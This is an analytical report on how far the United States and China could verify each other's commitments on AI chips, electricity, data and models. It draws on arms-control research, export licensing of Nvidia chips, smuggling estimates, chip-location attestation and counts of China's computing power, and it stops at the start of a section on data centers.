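# How far the United States and China could check each other's promises on AI chips, electricity, data and models

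## What the two governments could trade, and what checking a promise requires

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each controls something the other needs for it. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the specialised processors, or AI chips, that developers use to train and run large models. China has far more electricity to run them, and it dominates the refining of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for motors and weapons. Since 2022 Washington has required licences for the sale of the most capable AI chips to China, and Beijing has responded with export controls on minerals. The two governments bargain over these restrictions and also discuss the dangers of AI. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for those discussions, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree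 to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

A promise is of little use to a government that cannot check whether its rival is keeping it. How much a government can check varies greatly among chips, power stations, training data and AI models.

### Chips for magnets

An offset is a concession in one field given in return for a concession in another. The clearest recent example dates from the summer of 2025. In April, the Trump administration had restricted exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to Chinese customers. Beijing had by then stopped its rare-earth exports in retaliation for American tariffs. After talks in London in June, the United States announced that it would lift certain export controls in return for easier access to Chinese rare earths (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). In July, Nvidia said that Washington had assured it of licences for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick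 told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025). Fortune (2025) judged that the halt in rare-earth exports probably helped to bring the chips back.

Even here the terms are unclear. Lutnick gave no further detail, so outsiders could not tell how many chips were being traded for how many tonnes of magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in June that the London deal was not a quid pro quo, but a month later he described the H20 restriction as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London".

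Still, each side could tell fairly easily whether it was getting what it wanted, because both halves of the exchange were deliveries. A Chinese company knows whether its H20 chips have arrived, and an American motor manufacturer knows whether it has magnets, so neither government had to look inside the other's country. Checking is harder when one side promises to refrain from doing something at home.

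"Chips for safety" would be an exchange of that mixed kind. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, uses the phrase for a deal in which Washington eases its chip controls and Beijing commits to stronger AI safety measures. He thinks Washington should reject it in 2026 as it did in 2024, when American technical experts met Chinese diplomats in Geneva and found that the diplomats mainly wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would also keep export controls out of the AI talks, along with open-source policy and access to American models. Another reason for caution is that China could count the chips on arrival, while the United States would have to find out what had changed inside Chinese laboratories.

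Lopsided exchanges are not new in arms control. Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, describes American leaders from the 1940s onwards using negotiations to "offset", or counterbalance, Soviet strengths. Another essay in War on the Rocks urged the United States to look seriously at "deals with asymmetric terms". Monitoring can be lopsided too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which China monitors a slowdown of American AI work but faces little monitoring itself because it has few chips. The arrangement might also give China access to older American models.

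In 2026 the two countries have quite different things to trade. The United States leads in chips and intends to stay ahead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in November that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. China leads in electricity, generating more than twice as much a year as the United States, and in minerals. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers was due to expire that same November. American companies also lead in models, though perhaps not for long. Singer, writing in May, expected Chinese models to soon match Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 at finding security holes that experts had missed for decades. There is no agreed measure of which country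 leads in data.

### Looking in from outside, and being let in

Verification is any process one party uses to assess whether another is keeping an agreement. Governments can do much of it without the other side's permission, by photographing its territory from orbit, intercepting its communications, recruiting informants and reading the trade press. Diplomats call a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, when used this way, "national technical means". Cooperative verification requires the inspected side to take part, for example by allowing inspections, making declarations or accepting installed devices. A government can end cooperative verification by refusing to take part, but its only defense against satellites is to hide things.

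Cooperative checks are very informative, but states rarely allow them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that rivals who cut their armed forces together could keep the same balance of power for less money. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016. The paper argues that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully explain why rivals fail to make these cuts, because a state that wants to prove its good faith can let the other side in to check. That leaves the question of why states so seldom do this.

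One bargaining model has two states, A and B. In each period, A either takes a costly step against B (war, sanctions or a military build-up of its own) or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to allow monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest secretly in arms. The investment is costly and may fail. A may detect the investment, and is more likely to if B allows monitoring. If the investment succeeds, A sees that B is armed and has to offer it better terms. In a deal, B stays unarmed in return for a larger share, which A withdraws if it catches B investing.

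B will keep such a deal if the value of the reward, multiplied by the chance of losing it, is at least as large as his expected gain from cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring the model's discount on later periods, that the reward is worth 10 to B and new weapons would be worth 30. An attempt to build them costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten. The expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 2, so B must face at least a 20% chance of losing his reward. A successful attempt always reveals the cheating, which provides 10 percentage points of that chance. A's monitoring must provide the rest by catching about 11% of failed attempts. A must monitor much more closely if B can get the weapons faster. If attempts succeed one time in five, the expected gain from cheating is 5, the chance of losing the reward must reach 50%, and monitoring must catch 37.5% of failed attempts.

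If A can monitor B closely enough with its own satellites and spies, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise, B has to give A access. Under the transparency-security tradeoff, access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal secrets or weaknesses. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it. Past a certain degree of openness, A does better by exploiting what it has learned than by honouring the deal. B foresees this and refuses access. An open deal, in which B grants access, is possible only if the least monitoring that A needs is no more than the most that B can safely allow.

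In the model, a deal would always be available without the tradeoff, however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly A could respond, because B could show her everything at no risk to himself. Coe and Vaynman therefore blame the side effects of inspection when no deal is reached, since suspicion alone would not prevent one.

### Palaces, battleships and empty cupboards

They test the argument on Iraq between 1990 and 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the Soviet-American talks of the Cold War.

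Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States could not tell from outside whether the programmes had stopped. It had learned of much of the hidden biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in a family quarrel. Inspectors therefore wanted access to the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where Saddam lived, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping him alive. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Captured tapes record Iraqi officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request threatened the regime. Senior American officials took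 the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding something.

Other scholars argue instead that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons, and that the tradeoff mattered less. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, did establish the facts, at modest cost and during an insurgency. Their reply is fair on feasibility, although the group worked after Iraq's government had fallen.

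The interwar case comes closer to a bargain over several goods at once, because the same governments discussed ships, aircraft and armies, though they reached agreement only on ships. The naval treaties signed at Washington and London limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships. They had no provision for inspection and did not need one, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty wrote of ship numbers and gun sizes that "there can be no real doubt as to the facts in such matters". A limit on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Such inspection could work, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament after 1918 closely enough to satisfy even the French, but Britain refused to accept the same treatment. Its stocks of war material had sunk so low that the First Lord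 of the Admiralty feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", and France would then have doubted the British guarantee of its security.

These cases are persuasive evidence of the mechanism, since officials wrote the worry down at the time, but weaker evidence of how often it decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. That figure measures how important the settings were, not how much of the spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the tradeoff explains a substantial portion of all failures to control arms.

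They also name conditions that ease the problem. Better sensors let states check more from outside. A trusted third party can inspect and report only whether a state is complying, if neither side fears that the other has infiltrated it, as Iraq had good reason to fear. Open societies are easier to watch without inspectors. During the Cold War, American officials thought this put the United States at a disadvantage against a closed Soviet Union, and officials today have some cause to think the same about China.

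### Two properties of a technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why some goods are like the battleship and others like the bomber. The first is distinguishability, the ease of telling military from civilian use, which depends on what a technology looks like, how people make it, where they deploy it and how fast an owner can convert it. The lower the distinguishability, the more a monitor has to see. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes inspection more dangerous because a visitor who comes to look at one thing will learn about many others.

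The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb, so monitors have to go inside to see which. But nuclear facilities are separate from the rest of an army and an economy, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about tanks. Many governments have accepted such inspectors since the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. Battleships are easy to recognise, but shipyards are full of other secrets, so governments relied on their own intelligence. Long-range missiles became both recognisable and specialised, which is the easiest combination for arms control. The hardest is a technology that is in use everywhere and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this the dead zone and put drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since 1970 in it. They find only one arms control agreement there, the Biological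 Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems.

Their evidence covers 24 technologies and 29 episodes, far more than three case studies, but the episodes are unevenly spread. Sixteen episodes concern technologies that are recognisable and widely used, and only two fall into the easiest combination. The work is not an independent test of the earlier study, because Vaynman co-wrote both and they draw on some of the same history.

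Applying the scheme to an exchange between Washington and Beijing takes some extrapolation, because Vaynman and Volpe coded only weapons and the platforms that carry them. They left out components such as microprocessors and enabling technologies such as electricity, and said most of what they left out would count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They are pessimistic about AI because signs of military use would lie deep in a system's code, and access to that code would expose too much about other products and forces. The placements below follow their criteria, with an added column on whether an outsider can recognise the object at all, whatever its use.

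| Item | Telling military from civilian use | Integration | Recognising and counting the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Hard: the same processor can train a translation system or a targeting system, and the operator switches by loading other software | High and rising, though the most powerful chips are concentrated in data centers | Feasible at the factory or the border, harder after resale |
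| Power stations | Hard for the electricity, which serves barracks and bakeries alike | As high as for any technology | Easy: they are large and stay where they are |
| Training datasets | Hard: the same text can serve either purpose | High: they contain the records of ordinary business and private life | Very hard: a copy takes little time and leaves the original in place |
| AI models | Hard: a model that finds security holes for repair also finds them for attack | High and rising | Feasible after release, very hard before |

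All four items lie in or near the dead zone by the two original properties. The last column separates hardware from data and models, which matters because negotiators can limit an object itself, whoever owns it and whatever it is for, instead of limiting a particular use. Coe and Vaynman mention this possibility in a footnote on the interwar talks. The powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have removed the need to tell lorries from troop carriers, but the powers would have had to do without lorries. A ceiling on the number of AI chips, or on new generating capacity, works in the same way and would also restrict hospitals and factories.

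*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats verification as practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier development needs thousands of them, and few companies can make them. Under its plan, a coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory, much like counting battleships. But the coalition would also monitor what the chips are doing, and its inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to them, so the tradeoff between verification and secrecy applies in full.

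Vaynman and Volpe suggest a different way out of the dead zone, which is to make rules about behaviour instead of possession. Governments would then watch for the effects of an action, such as an attack on a power grid, without needing to see the system behind it. However, they would learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

### Five questions for each item

The two studies together suggest what to ask about any good that one government might offer or demand.

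1. What do the parties count? The naval powers counted tonnage and gun calibres. Chips and megawatts also come in units. "Responsible development" does not, and a promise of it leaves both sides arguing about what would break it.

2. Can the other side see it without permission? Where the answer is yes, a closed deal may be enough, and no inspector need enter either country.

3. How large is the error? The size that matters depends on how much a cheat could gain within it. British naval planners accepted that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage, since a large one would show. Errors also run the other way. Coe and Vaynman's model has no false alarms; they expect a modest rate of them to make little difference and a high rate to make deals harder to sustain, because a state that complies may get punished all the same.

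4. How might a party hide a violation? It may disguise the activity as a civilian one, or move it abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in other countries, as CNA reported. No count of the chips inside China would have caught that.

5. What would closer inspection give away? In Iraq it was the whereabouts and habits of one man. An engineer who can confirm what a data center is computing may also learn how its owner builds models, and a survey of power stations would make a useful list of targets.

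## Chips: licensed Nvidia sales and smuggled processors

AI chips are fairly easy to count when buyers acquire them openly. A legal sale leaves records with the seller, the licensing office and customs, so the United States has a good idea of how many Nvidia processors have legally entered China. It knows much less about smuggled chips, chips made by Chinese companies, and chips in data centers outside China that Chinese companies use over the internet.

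### What Nvidia could sell

Chip counts need a common unit because one new processor can do the work of several old ones. Analysts mostly use the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (released in 2022) that would give the same total performance. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter that tries to count every chip within China's reach, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit calculations per second by the H100's. By this measure, an H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, and a B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5.

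The H100-equivalent is a better measure of a chip's capacity for training than for inference, the running of finished models. Inference depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 unusually fast memory. According to *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. A company that uses its chips mostly to answer chatbot queries would therefore get far more out of a million H20s than the figure of 150,000 H100-equivalents suggests.

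ChinaTalk estimates that China has legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents of foreign AI chips, almost half of them H20s. It is more confident in this figure than in any other part of its count because the sellers are public companies whose filings give a good idea of their sales to China.

| Chip | Legal sales to China | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
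| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | After October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| Two AMD models | Various | 36,000 | 22,000 |

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted chip exports to China based on the chips' arithmetic speed and the speed of the connections between them. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Commerce restricted those too a year later, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20. In April 2025 Washington required a licence for the H20 as well, then agreed in July to allow sales as part of an exchange for rare-earth magnets. President Trump said in August that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the chip in China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation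 that tracks AI hardware, reports that Beijing restricted H20 imports and that sales did not resume.

### The H200 licences

In December 2025 Trump offered China a better chip, the H200, which has the same rated speed as the H100 and more memory. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced a presumption of refusal for such sales with case-by-case review. The rule took effect on 15 January 2026.

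The US licensing rule caps the processing power of a given chip that an exporter may send to China and Macau at 50% of what it has shipped of the same chip to customers in the United States. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, that this would allow about 900,000 H200s. American officials can check the cap without leaving the country, because both numbers come from the exporter's sales records.

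Every shipment must also pass through an independent laboratory in the United States, which picks a sample and certifies that the chips are no faster than the licence application claims. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military users, describe the buyer's physical security, and list any customers in China and seven other places who will use the chips remotely. A buyer that rents out the chips must not give the weights (learned parameters) of models trained on them to anyone the application did not name. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and the US government collects a 25% tariff when they enter.

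In July the list of licensed H200 buyers was growing, but shipments were negligible (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The American licences allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reported that Washington had approved ten buyers. If all ten had the same allowance, the total would be a million chips, close to the CNAS figure.

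By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland. The city lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

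Chinese companies still wanted the chips. In late October a server with eight H200s sold in China for about $900,000, three times the price a year earlier, according to Sen in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*. The Chinese government held back purchases because it wants its companies to buy Chinese processors. Beijing can easily verify an American offer of chips, but the offer may be worth less to it than to its companies, so Washington cannot count on a large concession in return.

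Even for the licensed trade, the figures do not match. Kress reported $2.4 billion in sales of these chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ended 25 October. At the maker's price, two batches of smuggled H100s in Epoch AI's list work out at about $25,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, and the 600,000 in Hong Kong would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the sales, or the Hong Kong number, which comes from unnamed people, may be wrong.

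### Where the paper trail ends

The sale of a licensed H200 creates records in both countries. The licence application lists the buyer, the chip's specifications and the expected remote users. The laboratory sends its certificate to BIS through the exporter. The exporter files an electronic declaration when the chips leave the country and must keep its records for five years. Chinese customs records the entry, and since 2026 a buyer has also needed Beijing's permission for each import.

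Serial numbers could tie a particular chip to this file, but the nine certifications that BIS requires do not include a list of them. Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers have the numbers, so an investigator who found an H200 in an unexpected place could trace it most quickly by asking the manufacturer.

BIS says it will confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate". That gives it real power in the United States, but it has no jurisdiction in China, so checking a buyer there depends on the cooperation of the buyer and the Chinese government. Sellers sometimes check buyers for their own reasons. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a broker who arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 restricted chips for a Chinese appliance manufacturer. Because the order was so large, Nvidia required its staff to inspect the site to make sure the customer had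 installed the equipment properly.

In practice, a chip can be traced only as far as its buyer. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so Chinese police have no reason to look for buyers who resell them in breach of an American licence.

### Estimating what smugglers moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the time, xAI, a leading American AI company, had about 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power.

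Epoch AI estimated the trade from both ends. At the export end, it collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The increase has the largest effect and the weakest basis. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10% to 80% (60% in a footnote). It based the central figure partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. A computer simulation that drew each uncertain number thousands of times gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

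Epoch AI estimated smuggling from the Chinese end by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling outside this market. The median estimate from this method was 700,000 chips.

The two medians are close, but this is only mildly reassuring. Several cases appear in both sets of evidence, and two allegations, against people at the server maker Supermicro and against a Singaporean company called Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents on the export side. The dealer figures come from CNAS (2025), which searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400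 for loose cards. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

ChinaTalk's estimate, also built on the CNAS work, is 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its author raised the estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, after the Supermicro indictment became public.

Customs data offers another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though trading partners' records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that merely pass through a port. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade records, found far less when it searched for individual shipments. It identified 50 diverted consignments of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India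 and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total. Smugglers have a strong incentive to keep chip names out of trade documents, and C4ADS counted only chips that were named.

### Two prosecutions and a missing 50,000

In the largest case, American prosecutors allege that several Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, all in April and May 2025, but prosecutors also allege that the front company lacked room for most of the servers it bought and sent most of them on. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the case became public, so officials had information that outside analysts lacked, and the same may be true of other cases now. A court has yet to decide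 whether the employees are guilty.

The case of Hao Global, a Texas company, is much smaller, but the evidence is firmer. The company pleaded guilty, and from the plea agreement Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China. The case became public in December 2025, when the Justice Department unsealed the plea.

The Megaspeed case came to light through a comparison of imports with inventory. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, whereas Nvidia had found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. Epoch AI, which treats the allegation as weaker evidence than an indictment, allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. The method would suit a treaty well because it needs only an import record and an on-site count, but it worked here because the data centers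 were in Malaysia and Nvidia could inspect them.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting them in data centers abroad. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have worked with data centers in Southeast Asia, and an engineer in Beijing can use a rented processor in Malaysia almost as well as a nearby one. Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its smuggling figures because American rules generally permitted such rentals when it wrote in April 2026.

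The US government tightened its rules twice in 2026. On 31 May it confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences to buy advanced chips wherever they operate, as explained in CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). On 16 November it issued a rule on renting chips, which BIS formally published three days later.

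The main provision applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This rating combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The limit equals 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

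The exporter must obtain the data center's records of its checks on tenants, including who directly or indirectly owns each one. If the data center will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, since an operator that later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

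BIS also imposed new licensing requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Lutnick says they present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories abroad.

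BIS maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, under a ban on exporting chips "for an entity" based in China. Lawyers writing in National Law Review were somewhat mocking about this claim, since the agency had said in 2025 that it would not enforce limits on such services. Either way, the rule does not cover data centers in the United States, and a Chinese company could still rent 500 H100s from each of several unconnected foreign operators, as long as no operator exceeded the limit for such customers.

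### Asking a chip where it is

A server could check roughly where a chip is if each chip held a secret cryptographic key. The server would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign it with the key and return it, and the server would measure how long the reply took. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. This is a form of attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about where it is or what it has run.

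In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the server's query, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the licence is for a data center in Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in China. A slower reply is inconclusive, since congestion or a detour can also cause delay. Using servers in several cities narrows the area further.

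Tampering with the delay alone does not help a smuggler, because he can slow a chip's answer but cannot speed it up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its *Mechanisms* paper explains that a well-resourced attacker could instead extract the chip's key and use it to fake the location, so that a small computer in Malaysia would answer for a processor in Shanghai. The institute thinks today's chips are not secure enough against a government that tries this.

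Measuring network delay also works poorly over short distances, which matters for the H200s in Hong Kong. A data center in Shenzhen may be only 30 km from one in Hong Kong, which changes the round-trip time by about 0.3 milliseconds. Ordinary variations in network traffic can easily hide a difference that small. If a licence allowed chips in Hong Kong but not across the border, somebody would still have to visit the data center to check that they were there.

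Congress has considered bills on both location checks and rented chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to carry a means of verifying their location. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, on rented computing, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The November rule now covers some of the same activity. In December 2025 Nvidia described software that can estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, but data center operators choose whether to install it, so a smuggler can leave it out.

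Beijing had already objected to the idea of tracking functions in chips. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the chip. The regulator cited American proposals for tracking functions but published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly against building in backdoors or remote off-switches, saying hackers would find them too.

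The complaint may have been partly a pretext, since Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, but the worry behind it is reasonable. A chip can report its location without giving outsiders control over it, but a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm that the reporting software does nothing else. Even an accurate report tells the United States where each chip is, including any in a government laboratory. Location checks therefore bring back the transparency-security tradeoff, even though no inspector crosses the border. Devices that report what a chip is computing, which come later, require still more trust.

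### Counting chips that never cross a border

Chips made in China do not appear in import records or in American exporters' accounts. Huawei, the largest producer, is not a listed company, so it does not publish regular shipment and revenue figures for investors as Nvidia does. Some smaller Chinese chip companies publish sales figures or have prepared to go public, and ChinaTalk relies on their documents.

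It estimates that since early 2024 China has acquired about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C, together equivalent to 700,000 H100s. The chip arms of Alibaba and Baidu, along with Cambricon, Hygon and several others, add about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The total is 904,000, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Much of the range comes from converting Huawei's chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's chip data also show Huawei overtaking Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that rated speed may not match performance in use.

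Forecasts for 2026 differ too. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or 1% to 2% of American output. Based on the rated speeds of the B300 and H100, that is about 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. The two forecasts are closer than they look, because Nvidia makes only part of the American total, but the Institute for Progress's upper figure is 2.6 times its lower one.

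Someone who knew how many processors Huawei's suppliers made could still overestimate the number of finished AI chips. Each chip also needs stacks of specialised fast memory, and China has had trouble getting enough of it under American restrictions.

An official Chinese figure would help only if it came with definitions. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech in which a government official put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second) at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit calculations, but 0.8 million if he meant 8-bit calculations, which an H100 does twice as fast. Any agreement that relied on declarations would have to settle such definitions before either side could accuse the other of cheating.

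### Adding up China's stock

ChinaTalk calculates the computing power that China can use as the sum of four terms, in H100-equivalents.

| Term | Central estimate | Published range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed and other legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 175,000 |
| Domestic output | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 540,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | 1,151,000 |
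| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 3.0 million |

Rented capacity contributes most to the uncertainty, followed closely by smuggled chips. Together they account for more than three-quarters of the combined width. Using Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling instead of ChinaTalk's raises the total to about 3.05 million and makes smuggling the least certain term. Legal imports account for 6% of the width.

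ChinaTalk presents the total as a 90% range, but its ends are the sum of the four low figures and the sum of the four high figures. The truth would lie near either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a rough calculation (adding the squares of the errors) gives about 2.2 to 4.0 million. But the errors may not be independent. If smuggling is harder than analysts think, for example, Chinese companies have probably rented more.

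A second ChinaTalk article, which worked backwards from the needs of China's AI models, also estimated about 2.8 million. The authors did not compare results until the end, but they still claim to be right only within an order of magnitude.

How much computing power China rents is uncertain because the cloud companies will not disclose it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that the four largest American ones would not say, when asked, what share of their capacity served Chinese firms. It puts the upper limit at roughly 9 million H100-equivalents, the amount available to rent out of about 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. That limit is too high to be of much use. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on rented chips, because of the delay between China and the data center. A reader objected that this delay does not prevent training, and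 he seems to be right, since the heavy data traffic in a training run is between chips in the same building.

This total is for roughly the end of 2025 and already needs revising. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are equivalent to 600,000 H100s, more than all earlier legal imports combined. Whether China can use them depends on a decision in Beijing and, while they stay in Hong Kong, on the electricity supply there.

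The estimates for rented and smuggled chips have the widest ranges, and they need different remedies. Rented chips are outside China, in countries where American companies do business, and the November rule requires exporters to collect customer records that would narrow the estimate without China's agreement. Smuggled chips are inside China, in private server rooms. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began. But that search would have to find perhaps a million undeclared H100-equivalents, and satellites can help only where the owners have gathered the chips in large buildings.

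## Data centers: what satellite images and permits show

A hundred thousand AI chips in one place need large buildings, a substation and a great deal of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. Commercial satellites photograph all of this, and anyone can buy the pictures.

Epoch AI uses such pictures to keep a public directory of large AI data centers. In late November 2026 it covered 96 sites, most of them in the United States, with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts (GW). IT power is the most electricity that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. With those included, the 96 sites could draw 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

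### Finding a site and reading its roof

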